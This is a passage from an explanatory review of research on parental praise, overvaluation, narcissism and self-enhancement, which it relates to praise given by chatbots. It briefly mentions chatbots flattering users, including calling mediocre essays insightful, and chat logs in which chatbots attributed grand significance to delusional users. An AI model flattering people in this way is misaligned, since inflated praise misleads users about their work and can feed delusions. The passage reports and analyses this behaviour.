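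Children who had received only two compliments pressed somewhat more (p = .049), perhaps because occasional praise is especially good at keeping people interested. But Brummelman and colleagues had not expected this result, and it was not significant when they excluded outliers.

Children with higher praise-addiction scores tended to have parents who considered them more special than other children (a correlation of 0.21). Brummelman and colleagues suggest that frequent praise from such parents may make children more sensitive to praise over time. But the same parent answered both questionnaires, and parents who see their child as exceptional may also notice or report more praise-seeking. The researchers surveyed the families only once, so they cannot tell whether the parents' view or the children's praise-seeking came first.

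The experiment tested only ten compliments in a short game, so it doesn't rule out a slower effect from years of praise. Brummelman and colleagues point out that people can't take praise at will, as they might a drug, because it has to come from someone else. Chatbots largely remove this obstacle, since a user can easily get more praise at any hour by submitting another essay. But easy praise may be less attractive. Brummelman and colleagues cite research suggesting that children seek praise less from a teacher who praises everyone regardless of achievement.

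### Replications and evidence from adults

No direct replication of the drawing experiment or the button task is known. The virtual-reality experiment comes closest to repeating the drawing experiment, but it used a different task, source of praise and outcome. It also had the same lead researcher and took place at the same museum. The new study that Brummelman added to an essay on self-esteem in June 2026 was about parents' conditional affection, not inflated praise.

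A replication of the drawing experiment would need about 250 children for an 80% chance of detecting an interaction as large as the original one. It would need about 450 if the true interaction were the size that remained after Verkoeijen and colleagues removed three children from the analysis. Recruiting more children with low self-esteem would help, because the original sample had so few.

No known experiments compare inflated with plain praise in adults, and no known studies measure praise addiction in adults in this way. The closest evidence in the 2016 review by Brummelman and colleagues is that "exceptional" test scores made adults with low self-esteem worry about their future performance. But the review doesn't count test scores as praise, because they rely on an objective standard. In research cited in the 2014 paper, many young adults said they would rather receive praise than eat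 their favourite food or see their best friend. This suggests that adults value praise highly, but not that it harms them or makes them want more.

In the 2014 paper, Brummelman and colleagues expected inflated praise to affect people less as they moved through adulthood, because adults tend to rely less on other people's evaluations. They also thought repeated praise might have larger and longer-lasting effects than the single sentence they tested. An adult who uses a chatbot every day is older than these children and exposed to far more praise, so it is hard to predict from these experiments whether the effects would be weaker or stronger.

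## Following praised children over time: self-esteem, narcissism and persistence

Most of the praise experiments described so far ended within an hour, and the longest lasted only weeks. Developmental psychologists have followed families for much longer, some for more than five years. They record how parents see or praise their children, then return months or years later to see how the children have changed. This lets researchers study the praise children hear at home and detect effects that build too slowly to show up in a laboratory experiment.

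However, nobody assigns parents at random to praise more or less. If heavily praised children turn out differently, the praise may have changed them, or their parents may have been responding to something in the child. Genes or family income could also affect both how much parents praise and how children turn out. Measuring praise before the outcome helps only partly, because a parent can notice that a child is losing confidence before the child reports it on a questionnaire.

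### Overvaluation, warmth and narcissism

In the best-known of these studies, *Origins of narcissism in children* (2015), Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues surveyed 565 children and their parents four times, six months apart. The children were Dutch and aged 7 to 11 at the start, according to Ohio State University's *How parents may help create their own little narcissists*. The researchers wanted to compare two theories. In social learning theory, children become narcissistic by adopting their parents' inflated view of them. In psychoanalytic theory, children who lack affection at home look for admiration elsewhere.

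Parents filled in a questionnaire on overvaluation, the belief that one's child is more special and entitled than other children. Children answered questions about their narcissism and self-esteem. *Climbing up or falling down*, a later study that used the same two scales, gives "My child is more special than other children" as a typical statement for parents and "I am a very special person" for children. Parents and children rate each statement from 0 (not at all true) to 3 (completely true).

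Brummelman and colleagues analysed the answers with a cross-lagged panel model, which uses each survey to predict the next:

Narcissism at the next survey = a × narcissism now + b × overvaluation now + error

The first term accounts for how narcissistic the child already was, so b shows whether overvalued children became more narcissistic than their earlier scores would predict. Knowt's *Origins of Narcissism in Children*, a set of study notes on the paper, lists b as 0.068 for mothers' overvaluation and 0.066 for fathers'. Lack of warmth did not predict narcissism. Warmth did predict self-esteem (0.064 for mothers and 0.108 for fathers), while overvaluation did not.

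These effects are very small. If the coefficients refer to points on the scales, a child whose mother scores one point higher on overvaluation would score 0.068 points higher on narcissism six months later. Given the spread of scores in *Climbing up or falling down*, that would be about 0.08 standard deviations of narcissism for each standard deviation of overvaluation, enough to move an average child from the 50th percentile to the 53rd.

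A small effect could still add up. Suppose a mother stays one standard deviation above average in overvaluation, and 70% of any difference in her child's narcissism carries over from one survey to the next. After three intervals the child would be about 0.18 standard deviations above average in narcissism, and the difference would eventually level off at about 0.27. Arguments that years of praise matter more than a single compliment usually depend on this kind of accumulation, but the calculation holds only if overvaluation causes the change in narcissism.

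The same coefficient can arise without any causation. Suppose overvaluation and narcissism correlate at 0.25 in every survey, perhaps because of shared genes, and children's narcissism scores correlate at 0.7 from one survey to the next. The standard regression formula then gives:

b = 0.25 × (1 − 0.7) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.08

This happens because a single questionnaire measures a child's usual level of narcissism imperfectly. The parent's answers contain extra information about that level, so they help predict the child's next score even if they don't influence it. These correlations are invented, but they show that a little confounding is enough to produce an effect of this size.

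Parents reported the overvaluation and children reported the narcissism, so one person's habit of giving high ratings can't explain the link between them. The self-esteem result is weaker in this respect because children reported both their self-esteem and the parental warmth that predicted it. A child who feels good about themselves may also describe their parents as warmer.

### Believing a child is special and saying so

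In the 2015 study, researchers measured what parents believed about their children, not how often they praised them, though Scientific American presented the result as evidence about praise in its headline, *Too Much Praise Promotes Narcissism*. Parents who think their child is exceptional may praise the child a lot, but they may also argue with teachers over marks or expect the child to get the best part in the school play. Any of these could teach a child to feel entitled.

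The belief also has little to do with how well the child performs. *My Child Is God's Gift to Humanity* (Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the overvaluation scale, found that overvalued children were no more intelligent than others and did no better in school or on tests. Overvaluation resembles a chatbot's praise for mediocre essays, which is also poorly matched to quality.

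Overvaluing parents, however, tend to approve of their children only if the children live up to high standards. *Early physiological indicators of narcissism and self-esteem in children* quotes a statement that such parents endorse: "I would find it disappointing if my child was just a 'regular' child". The child gets admiration along with a threat of losing it. A chatbot that calls every essay insightful never shows disappointment in an ordinary one, so it may create less pressure.

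In everyday praise, chatbots also don't usually tell users that they are better than other people. The messages in delusional users' chat logs that attributed grand significance to the users or their ideas come much closer to overvaluation. If the 2015 result applies to chatbots at all, it probably applies more to such messages than to "great question".

### Other tests of overvaluation

No known study has repeated the four surveys with new families, but several have found the same link at a single point in time. *The Apple of Daddy's Eye*, an Italian study of 519 children, found that overvaluation partly accounted for the resemblance between fathers' and children's narcissism. In the museum study of praise addiction, Brummelman and colleagues also found that the parents of more narcissistic children overvalued them more but were no less warm. The link therefore seems fairly reliable, though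 these studies can't show whether the overvaluation or the narcissism came first.

In *Narcissistic traits in young people*, older participants recalled their childhoods, and those who remembered more overvaluation were considerably more likely to have grandiose traits. But people who think they are exceptional may be more likely to remember their parents thinking so too. The link with overvaluation by fathers was weaker among participants who remembered their fathers as caring, so any effect may depend on the rest of the relationship.

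Wetzel and Robins (2016), in *Are Parenting Practices Associated with the Development of Narcissism?*, followed 674 Mexican-origin families over time. They measured parents' warmth, hostility and monitoring, and two parts of children's narcissism, feeling superior and exploiting others. Parents' hostility when the child was 12 was associated with more exploitativeness later. The study is not a replication because it did not measure overvaluation, but it suggests that "narcissism" covers traits with different origins. Flattery seems more likely to affect feelings of superiority than willingness to exploit people.

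### Five minutes of praise and later self-esteem

For *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates*, Brummelman and colleagues filmed 120 Dutch parents giving their children, aged 7 to 11, a short set of arithmetic exercises, and counted how often each parent gave inflated and plain praise. They then measured the children's self-esteem and narcissism in three further waves.

Children who had received more inflated praise later had slightly lower self-esteem, with standardised effects of about −0.10 to −0.12. A child whose parent gave one standard deviation more inflated praise than average would score at about the 46th percentile of self-esteem, rather than the 50th. Inflated praise also predicted higher narcissism, but only in children who already had high self-esteem. Plain praise did not predict self-esteem or narcissism.

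Both the self-deflation and self-inflation hypotheses therefore got some support, though the second only for confident children. The self-inflation result seems to conflict with the drawing experiment, in which inflated praise encouraged confident children to choose harder figures. Both results could be right, since a child can become more conceited and more willing to take on difficult work at the same time. Researchers therefore can't judge from a single outcome whether inflated praise is good or bad for confident children.

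The study measured praise from very little speech. In the similar five-minute home session described earlier, parents gave only one or two inflated compliments on average, so the researchers were ranking families by roughly a sentence or two each, spoken on camera. A noisy measure like this usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is, so the true effect of inflated praise could be stronger than −0.12. But it also makes the estimate depend on a few chance remarks.

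The sample of 120 families was also small. A researcher would need about 650 families for an 80% chance of detecting a simple correlation of 0.11, and with 120 the chance is only about 22%. Brummelman and colleagues' model was more sensitive than a simple correlation because it accounted for earlier self-esteem. The narcissism result deserves more caution because it depends on a difference between children with high and low self-esteem, and estimating such a difference takes more data than estimating an average.

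Reverse causation is a particular worry here because adults tend to inflate their praise for children who seem insecure. Controlling for self-esteem at the start removes much of this problem, but perhaps not all. For example, a father who sees that his daughter has begun to dread maths may say "incredibly good!" to cheer her up, and her self-esteem may then fall because of that dread rather than the praise. The researchers filmed the families only once, so they couldn't check whether a fall in self-esteem led to more inflated praise later.

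A trial could settle this by training some parents, chosen at random, to replace inflated praise with plain praise and then following all the children for a year or two. No such trial is known. A similar trial would be much easier to run with a chatbot, because a developer can change its praise by editing its instructions.

### What twins add

Narcissistic parents tend to overvalue their children, and they also pass on their genes. Overvaluation could therefore predict a child's narcissism without causing it. The 2015 researchers acknowledged that narcissism is partly genetic and temperamental, as AFP reported in *Telling kids they're special may foster narcissism* (2015), but a study with one child per family can't separate the effect of genes from the effect of overvaluation.

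Twin studies can separate genetic influences on narcissism from environmental ones. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose identical twins' narcissism scores correlate at 0.50 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. In the simplest model, the share of variation due to genes is twice the difference between these correlations, or 50%. Subtracting this from the identical twins' correlation leaves 0% for the shared environment, meaning anything other than genes that makes siblings in the same home alike. The other 50% is due to the nonshared environment, which covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

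*Narcissism Runs in Families Due to Genetics* (2026) reports almost exactly this split. The study used an extended twin family design, which includes relatives other than the twins and so can test whether parents pass on narcissism by how they raise their children. BBC Science Focus explains in *We're finally uncovering what really causes narcissism, say scientists* that parents and children resembled each other in narcissism because of shared genes. According to PsyPost's *Narcissism runs in the family but not because of parenting*, the shared family environment contributed almost nothing.

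Earlier estimates of the genetic share of narcissism varied widely. ScienceAlert's *Large twin study reveals a surprise about narcissism* mentions a 1993 study of 175 twin pairs that put it at around 60%, whereas BBC Science Focus describes a 2014 study that found 23% for grandiosity and 35% for entitlement. The 2026 study is much larger than the 1993 one, but the figure probably depends on the questionnaire and the participants' age.

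These results make a large effect of overvaluation less likely. If narcissistic parents strongly influenced their children by overvaluing them, the twin study should have found some resemblance that genes couldn't explain. But the study could easily have missed a small effect. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations accounts for less than 1% of the differences between children, and even the accumulated 0.27 in the earlier example accounts for about 7%.

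Parents may also treat siblings differently. If a mother considers her elder son a genius and his brother ordinary, any effect of this counts as nonshared environment in a twin analysis, and nonshared environment explains half of the variation in narcissism. The effects of machine praise would mostly count as nonshared too, since two siblings can have very different conversations with a chatbot. So even if narcissism doesn't depend on the shared home, we can infer little about whether individual flattery affects it.

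Heritability also describes differences between people under current conditions. If everyone started receiving the same amount of flattery, average narcissism could rise while the genetic share of those differences stayed at 50%. Height, for example, is highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

Evidence on whether parenting in general affects later personality is mixed. *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality* (2025) found that some of the same genes may influence both how adolescents see their parents and their own personality problems as adults. But Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues, in *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood*, compared twins with each other and found that differences in how their parents had treated them predicted later personality. This comparison rules out family income and, for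 identical twins, genes as explanations, but parents may treat twins differently because the twins already behave differently. Sadri and Yates (2026), in *Maternal narcissism during childhood and adolescent narcissism*, also stress that children shape how their parents behave, and suggest that this may be why parents and children resemble each other only modestly in narcissism.

### Praise for effort and later beliefs

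Other researchers have asked whether ordinary praise for effort helps children in the long term. The psychologist Elizabeth Gunderson and colleagues filmed 53 children at home between 14 and 38 months old, counted how their parents praised them, and interviewed the children at age 7 or 8. Those whose parents had given more process praise were more likely to believe that people can improve their abilities and to enjoy a challenge. But early person praise did not predict a belief in fixed ability, although the theory from laboratory studies suggests it should.

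Gunderson and colleagues later followed the same children until they were 9 or 10. Child and Family Blog's *Praise for toddlers predicts cognitive development in the long term* reports that early process praise was linked to children's motivation at about age 8, which was linked to higher achievement over the next two years. The gap between children who had received more process praise and those who had received less also grew. But *Peer Feedback Reflects the Mindset and Academic Motivation of Learners* notes that Gunderson and colleagues found no direct relation between process praise and achievement.

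These two statements are compatible. Suppose children who receive one standard deviation more process praise tend to score 0.3 standard deviations higher on growth mindset, and children who score one standard deviation higher on growth mindset tend to score 0.3 standard deviations higher on achievement. The effect of praise on achievement through mindset would be 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. With 53 children, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant, so an effect of 0.09 would usually not be significant when praise is compared directly with achievement.

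The claim about achievement therefore depends on two links, and neither came from an experiment. Parents who praise effort may also read to their children more, or may believe in hard work and keep saying so over the next seven years. Growth-mindset lessons have raised achievement only slightly on average, which is also a reason to doubt the second link. The result about children's beliefs is more direct, although it too comes from only 53 families.

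### Persistence from age four to eight

A larger study in California measured what children did rather than what they believed. Francis, Boullion and Yates, in *Evaluating the Impact of Parental Praise on Children's Problem-Solving Persistence*, filmed 250 four-year-olds for 20 minutes as they worked with a parent or other caregiver on difficult tasks, such as sorting beads by colour and shape. The researchers noted whether each type of praise occurred during each of the four tasks, and other observers rated the child's persistence from 1 to 7. Four years later, 206 of the families came back for similar tasks, and new observers rated the children again.

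Francis and colleagues found that process praise predicted more persistence at age eight (a standardised effect of 0.21), after controlling for persistence at age four, IQ, how much the parent talked and several other factors. Person praise predicted less persistence. Ambiguous praise, their third type, also predicted more persistence (0.17). It included comments on outcomes, such as "That was impressive!", and vague ones, such as "There you go!"

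This third result may be the most relevant to chatbots, which mostly praise the outcome. It agrees with the experiment in which girls who had heard product praise still liked the puzzles weeks after failing at them. However, the parents watched the child work and could praise the child when a bead landed in the right pile. A chatbot that praises a finished essay can't respond to effort as it happens, and its praise is more likely to be undeserved.

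The benefits of process and ambiguous praise are also less certain than the coefficients suggest. Neither type had a significant simple correlation with later persistence, and both effects appeared only after the researchers added the controls. This can happen when different types of praise are correlated. Suppose process and person praise correlate at 0.5, person praise correlates with persistence at −0.2, and process praise doesn't correlate with persistence at all. A regression with both types in it would then give process praise an effect of +0.13 and person praise an effect of −0.27.

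In this example, process praise may help, with its benefit hidden because parents who give a lot of it also say "You're so smart!" Or the positive figure may be an artefact of separating correlated habits. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. The result for person praise is firmer, because it correlated negatively with persistence both before and after the adjustments.

Francis and colleagues published in an undergraduate research journal, but their sample was nearly five times as large as Gunderson's and much more diverse. The eight-year-olds also worked alongside their parents, so a child may have kept going because the parent was encouraging that day. The study therefore doesn't show how long these children would persist alone, or with homework four years after being praised for sorting beads. And since praise made up only about 5% of what the parents said, the rest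 of the conversation could matter more.

### Whether a praised generation became more narcissistic

If praise slowly makes children narcissistic, a generation that grew up with a lot of it should be more narcissistic than earlier ones. Many commentators believe this happened to Americans born after about 1970, whose parents and schools tried hard to raise their self-esteem. The Dutch researchers treated the rise as fact in the opening of their abstract for *Origins of narcissism in children*, but a later chapter, *Can praise contribute to narcissism in children?* (2021), calls the evidence only "suggestive".

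The claim comes mainly from the psychologist Jean Twenge. In 2008, Twenge and colleagues combined 85 samples of American college students who had taken the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) between 1979 and 2006. People taking the NPI choose between two statements at a time, one more narcissistic than the other. Average scores had risen by about a third of a standard deviation, so nearly two-thirds of recent students scored above the earlier average.

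Trzesniewski, Donnellan and Robins disputed this almost at once, finding no increase among University of California students over roughly the same period. Twenge and her colleagues replied that the universities had admitted more Asian American students, who tended to score lower, and that this had hidden a rise. Both sides used data from whichever students had filled in the questionnaire, so a change in who went to college or took psychology courses could be mistaken for a change between generations.

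Twenge and colleagues later extended their analysis to 2013 in *Egos deflating with the Great Recession*, adding 58,287 students from one university and 14,319 from another. Narcissism scores rose from 1982 to 2008 and then fell back to their 1980s level. The researchers thought the economic crisis had made young people less self-important. They also considered other explanations, including the spread of social media, which PsyPost discusses in *Study finds narcissism levels dropped in the United States*.

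This reversal is hard to reconcile with the simple theory that a childhood full of praise makes students narcissistic. Students tested in 2015 were born in the mid-1990s, well after the enthusiasm for self-esteem had reached American schools, so under that theory their scores should have stayed high. The recession could have outweighed the effect of praise, but then a strong economy might also have caused the earlier rise.

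The rise itself may partly reflect changes in how people read the questions. *The narcissism epidemic is dead; long live the narcissism epidemic* (Wetzel, Brown and colleagues, 2017) compared 1,166 students from the 1990s with 33,647 from the 2000s and 25,412 from the 2010s. The analysis accounted for the possibility that equally narcissistic students in different decades would answer the same item differently. For example, a student in 2010 might call themselves a natural leader because school had taught them to write that on applications. After adjustment for such differences, narcissism fell slightly from the 1990s to the 2010s.

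*A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?*, the largest analysis so far, also found a decline. Oberleiter, Stickel and Pietschnig combined NPI scores from 1,105 studies and 546,225 people tested between 1982 and 2023. Scores were lower in later years in nearly every analysis. *Is Narcissism Really on the Rise Among Younger Generations?*, a plain-language account of the same work, adds that the participants came from 55 countries and had an average age of 27. The researchers found no upward trend in the United States or among college students, the two groups for which Twenge had claimed a rise.

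Age may help explain why the idea of a narcissistic generation persists. *Development of narcissism across the life span* (2024) pooled studies that followed the same people over time and found that narcissism typically declines from childhood to old age, and that this holds for people born in different periods. Older adults who think twenty-year-olds are more narcissistic than themselves will therefore often be right, but they may forget that they were the same at that age.

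The absence of a rise removes a popular argument that praise is harmful, but doesn't show that praise is harmless. None of these analyses recorded how much praise each participant had received. A small effect in some children, such as the confident ones in the 2017 study, would hardly affect a national average, and other social changes could cancel it out.

For the same reason, a future rise in NPI scores would not be enough to show that chatbots caused it. The largest analysis includes scores only up to 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, so almost all of them come from people who had never been praised by a modern chatbot. Researchers can use these scores as a baseline, but they would also need to know who had used a flattering chatbot, how often, and how narcissistic those people were beforehand.

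## Whether people who overrate themselves do better or worse

Suppose a chatbot's praise gave the student a lasting, inflated opinion of their essays. Their calibration would be worse by definition, but they might also be happier or more willing to try hard topics. Psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether overrating themselves harms people. Hardly any of this research involves praise, so it mostly concerns people who formed their high opinions in some other way.

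### The case for mild illusions

In *Illusion and Well-Being*, Taylor and Brown (1988) argued against the traditional view in psychology that mentally healthy people see themselves accurately. They described three "positive illusions" common among ordinary people: overly favourable views of themselves, exaggerated beliefs about how much they control, and unrealistic optimism. They thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively, especially after negative feedback.

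Taylor and Brown cited as part of their evidence that most people rate themselves above average. In one study they cite, students rated their own friendliness and assertiveness in a group task more favourably than observers did. People who were moderately depressed or had low self-esteem described themselves in a more balanced way, so Taylor and Brown associated realism with distress rather than health.

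The claim that depressed people judge themselves more realistically has not held up well. Dev, Moore and colleagues found no good evidence for it in *Sadder ≠ Wiser* (2022), a preregistered study of 380 people. Even a reliable link would not show whether losing one's illusions causes depression or the reverse.

Researchers can't tell from a whole group's self-ratings which people are mistaken. If 80% of a class say they write better than the median student, at least 30% of the class must be wrong, but the others may be right. To find out whether overrating helps, researchers have to compare each person's self-rating with an outside standard.

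### Early benefits and later costs

Colvin and Block were early critics of the theory. Taylor and Brown (1994), in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited*, replied that people had misunderstood how to test it. A year later Colvin, Block and Funder published new data comparing people's descriptions of themselves with ratings by trained examiners or friends. In two samples followed over time, people who described themselves too favourably had poorer social skills and worse adjustment five years before and five years after the comparison. In a laboratory study, such people behaved in ways that observers thought would put others off.

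*Self-illusions come back to bite students*, in Science News, reports that Robins and Beer (2001) found both benefits and costs. They first had 360 college students work on a decision-making task in teams of five and then rank each member's contribution. Compared with their teammates' rankings, about a third of the students greatly overestimated their own contribution, and nearly one in ten markedly underestimated it. Only the overestimators felt much happier afterwards. They usually knew that their teammates thought less of them but dismissed those opinions as inaccurate.

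Robins and Beer also interviewed 508 undergraduates, most of them every year until they were seniors. Here the self-enhancers were students who expected much higher college grades than their school grades and test scores justified. They began happy and confident, but their self-esteem and interest in their studies declined each year. After four years, they had done no better academically than other students and were no more likely to graduate.

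The students who overrated themselves had apparently done no worse, so the decline was in how they felt and how involved they were, not in their results. Robins suggested that such students work hard as long as their performance doesn't threaten their opinion of themselves, then withdraw when it does. Some of the decline may have another explanation. A student who happens to start college in unusually high spirits will probably overestimate their future grades and report high self-esteem, and both will then drift back to normal. But this would explain a drop in the first year better than a decline that continued for four years.

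*Long-Term Costs of Inflated Self-Estimate on Academic Performance among Adolescent Students* reports a similar pattern in grades. The study followed 308 junior-college second-language students for two years. Students with inflated self-estimates did slightly better than others on the first of three assessments, but worse on the next two.

Robins later worked on another four-year study, of 264 college students. *Positive illusions in the academic context* (Chung, Schriber and Robins, 2016) found that overrating rose or fell during college depending on how it was measured. When students compared themselves with their peers, those who overrated themselves tended to have good outcomes. Much of the disagreement about positive illusions may therefore be about measurement.

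### Why subtracting a test score misleads

The obvious way to measure overrating is to subtract a person's test score from their self-rating, but the invented class below shows how this can mislead. Students rate their ability out of 10 and take a test marked out of 10. Their happiness depends only on how highly they rate themselves, and their later grades depend only on ability.

| Student | Self-rating | Test score | Self-rating minus test score | Happiness | Later grade |
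| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Cleo | 4 | 8 | −4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dan | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Overrating has no effect on anything in this class. Ben overrates himself and Ana doesn't, but they are equally happy. Ben's grades are as low as Dan's, though Dan judges himself accurately. Yet because the difference score is self-rating minus ability, it correlates at 0.71 with happiness through the self-rating and at −0.71 with grades through ability. A researcher who relied on it would wrongly conclude that overrating themselves makes students happier and lowers their grades.

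This looks uncomfortably like the published evidence. The same problem arises when researchers use other people's ratings as the standard. Examiners will probably give a badly adjusted person low ratings, and those ratings alone can make that person count as a self-enhancer. Zuckerman and Knee raised this objection to Colvin, Block and Funder's results in 1996.

Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test*, recommend keeping the two measurements separate:

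Outcome = β₀ + β₁ × self-view + β₂ × ability + error

Under this test, overrating goes with a better outcome only if β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative. A positive β₁ means that among people of equal ability, those with higher opinions of themselves do better. A negative β₂ means that among people with equal opinions of themselves, those with less ability do better. For happiness in the invented class, β₁ is 1 but β₂ is 0, so the data fail the test. They would pass only if Ben were happier than Ana.

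Other researchers have disputed the method, and Humberg and colleagues replied that one critique addressed only one of the two conditions. However, the test is strict. If overrating made people slightly happier but ability made them happier still, β₂ would be positive and the test would miss the benefit of overrating.

Response surface analysis adds the square of each measurement and the product of the two to this equation. The outcome can then be plotted as a curved surface above a grid, with self-view along one side and ability along the other. If accuracy is best, the surface has a ridge where self-view equals ability. If slight overrating is best, the ridge lies where self-view is a little higher than ability. If only a high opinion of oneself matters, the surface rises with self-view and doesn't change with ability.

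Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019), in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, used such surfaces to compare six hypotheses at once. Earlier researchers had usually tested one hypothesis against no effect. They had data on 2,823 people from five studies, with tests of reasoning or vocabulary and six measures of adjustment. For most of these measures, the best predictor was simply how highly people rated themselves. The evidence generally went against the hypotheses that accuracy is best and that a little overrating is best, though a few results favoured overrating.

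So a student who thinks highly of their mediocre essays may be about as content as one who thinks equally highly of good ones. This would count against both sides of the original debate, since the illusion itself would neither help nor harm. But these correlations with adjustment don't show what happens when an employer or examiner relies on the work.

### How self-enhancers feel and how others see them

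*Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018), the largest review of the subject, combined 299 samples totaling 126,916 adults. It separates people's own well-being from other people's opinions of them.

| Outcome | Average association with self-enhancement |
| --- | --- |
| Own reports of well-being | 0.18 |
| Well-being as judged by others | 0.12 |
| Later well-being, allowing for earlier well-being | 0.14 |
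| Overall impression made on strangers | 0.11 |
| Overall impression made on people who had already met them | −0.04 (not significant) |

Self-enhancers tend to have somewhat higher well-being than other people. The correlation is 0.18, which means someone one standard deviation above average in self-enhancement would typically be at about the 57th percentile of well-being. The association was about the same in American and East Asian samples, and in people going through hardships such as illness. Strangers also tend to like self-enhancers slightly more, but this advantage disappears once people know them.

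How people who overrate themselves come across to others depends on what they overrate. Those who overrated their competence or assertiveness seemed more capable and dominant to others (0.21) but less warm (−0.10). A student who overrates their essays would belong to this group.

The result for later well-being does not necessarily contradict Robins and Beer, because the two papers measured different outcomes. Dufner and colleagues looked mainly at happiness and depression, whereas the students in the 2001 study lost self-esteem and interest in their work, and a person can be fairly cheerful but have stopped trying. The long-term estimate also comes from only 10 studies and 1,432 people.

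Most of the studies in the review didn't check self-ratings against an outside standard. They used questionnaires on narcissism or on giving socially desirable answers, or asked people to compare themselves with others. The 25 studies that compared self-ratings with test scores or other people's ratings found nearly the same association with well-being (0.20). Dufner and colleagues take this to mean that self-enhancement produces the effect and actual ability doesn't. But a high self-view could produce the effect whether or not it is accurate, as most of the results suggested in the 2019 paper, which Dufner also worked on.

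The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack makes a more basic objection on the blog Replication Index, which is that people who rate themselves highly on everything will rate both their personality and their happiness highly, so the two will correlate even if the illusions have no effect on happiness. Schimmack and Hyunji Kim tried to avoid this problem by studying 458 families, each made up of a student and both parents. They measured each person's well-being by what all three family members agreed on. A general tendency to rate oneself favourably did not significantly predict this shared measure, though it did predict people's own ratings of their well-being.

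Dufner and colleagues' figure of 0.12 for judgements by others partly answers this objection, and the figure was 0.25 in the six studies that used mental health experts and a sound method. But Schimmack notes that many of the studies with outside judges measured illusions with social desirability scales, which partly reflect real differences in personality. In two of them, which tracked groups of strangers getting to know each other, the correlation between self-enhancement and how well adjusted someone seemed started at about 0.35 and later became negative. The benefit to self-reported well-being is probably real, but it is much less certain that other people can see it.

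### What is solid about overrating

The better-than-average effect is among the more reliable findings in psychology. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, combined 291 samples with more than 950,000 participants. People rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above their average peer, and publication bias seemed to explain little of this. The effect was larger for personality traits than for abilities. In 2021, Ziano, Mok and Feldman replicated one of the classic experiments with 1,573 Americans, who again considered desirable traits more typical of themselves than of the average person.

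People who claim to be above average can be right, even when most of their group claims the same. If nine drivers have no accidents and a tenth has ten, the average is one accident, and nine of the ten drivers are better than average. Moore and Healy also found that people place themselves below others on hard tasks, which is another reason not to assume that everyone overrates themselves at everything.

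The Dunning-Kruger effect is controversial. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. Those in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice it, since someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar can't spot their own mistakes.

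Critics reply that a similar pattern would appear if everyone were equally bad at judging themselves. Suppose the average student guesses that they are at the 65th percentile, and each extra 10 percentile points of real standing raises the guess by only 2. The bottom quarter, at the 12.5th percentile on average, would then guess 57.5 and overestimate themselves by 45 points. The top quarter, at the 87.5th, would guess 72.5 and underestimate themselves by 15, even though neither group is worse than the other at judging itself. Luck also exaggerates the overestimates at the bottom, because some of the lowest scorers are better than their scores suggest.

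Gignac and Zajenkowski therefore looked for signs of poor self-judgement among low scorers that these artefacts wouldn't produce. If Kruger and Dunning were right, low scorers' estimates of their own intelligence should be more scattered than other people's, or follow their real scores less closely. *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* (2020) compared 929 people's estimates with their scores on a reasoning test and found neither pattern.

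Kruger and Dunning gave some participants a short lesson in logic, after which the weakest students judged their earlier answers more accurately. Regression to the mean can't easily explain that improvement. In 2021, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths compared mathematical models of how people estimate their scores in grammar and logic. The better fit came from a model in which poor performers were worse at telling whether each answer was right.

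The dramatic gap in the original graph is probably mostly an artefact, with a smaller real difference in some skills. Both sides accept that weak performers overestimate themselves on average, but they disagree about why. The explanation matters for machine praise because, if weak writers really are worse at judging their own essays, they are less able to check a chatbot's opinion against their own, and flattery might mislead them more than it misleads good writers.

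### Whether overconfidence helps children learn

Young children greatly overestimate themselves, and some psychologists have thought this useful. In *The adaptive nature of children's overestimation in a strategic memory task*, Shin, Bjorklund and Beck (2007) asked children from kindergarten to third grade to predict, before studying each of several sets of items, how many they would remember. The most overconfident children seemed to improve more, or decline less, than the others. The researchers suggested that confidence keeps children trying.

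In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeated the study with 30 children aged 6 to 8 and found the same pattern. But the highly overconfident children had started with lower recall, and by the end the two groups remembered about the same amount.

The 2007 method uses the first score to measure both overconfidence and improvement, so an unusually low first score raises both. Imagine a girl who always predicts 12 words and usually remembers 8. If she remembers 6 in the first round, she counts as overconfident by 6 words and will probably improve by 2 in the next round. If she remembers 10, she counts as overconfident by only 2 and will probably get worse by 2. Her confidence is the same in both cases and doesn't affect her memory. Hu and colleagues also simulated 1,000 children whose overconfidence had no effect on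 learning, and the 2007 method still made it look beneficial.

### Holding a high opinion of oneself and being given one

The people in most of these studies had formed their opinions of themselves over years, for reasons nobody recorded. A cheerful temperament could make someone both happy and generous in judging their own work. Happiness could also raise people's opinions of themselves. In either case, giving a less cheerful person the same high opinion wouldn't necessarily make them happier.

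Hu and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that randomly assigned people to receive an inflated self-view. They had 64 children wear a device that supposedly assessed memory from brain activity. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All*, half the children heard before each task that the device had found their memory excellent, and the rest heard that it was poor. The false results changed the children's confidence, but recall changed by about the same amount in both groups. When the researchers sorted the same children by the 2007 method, the apparent benefit of overconfidence reappeared.

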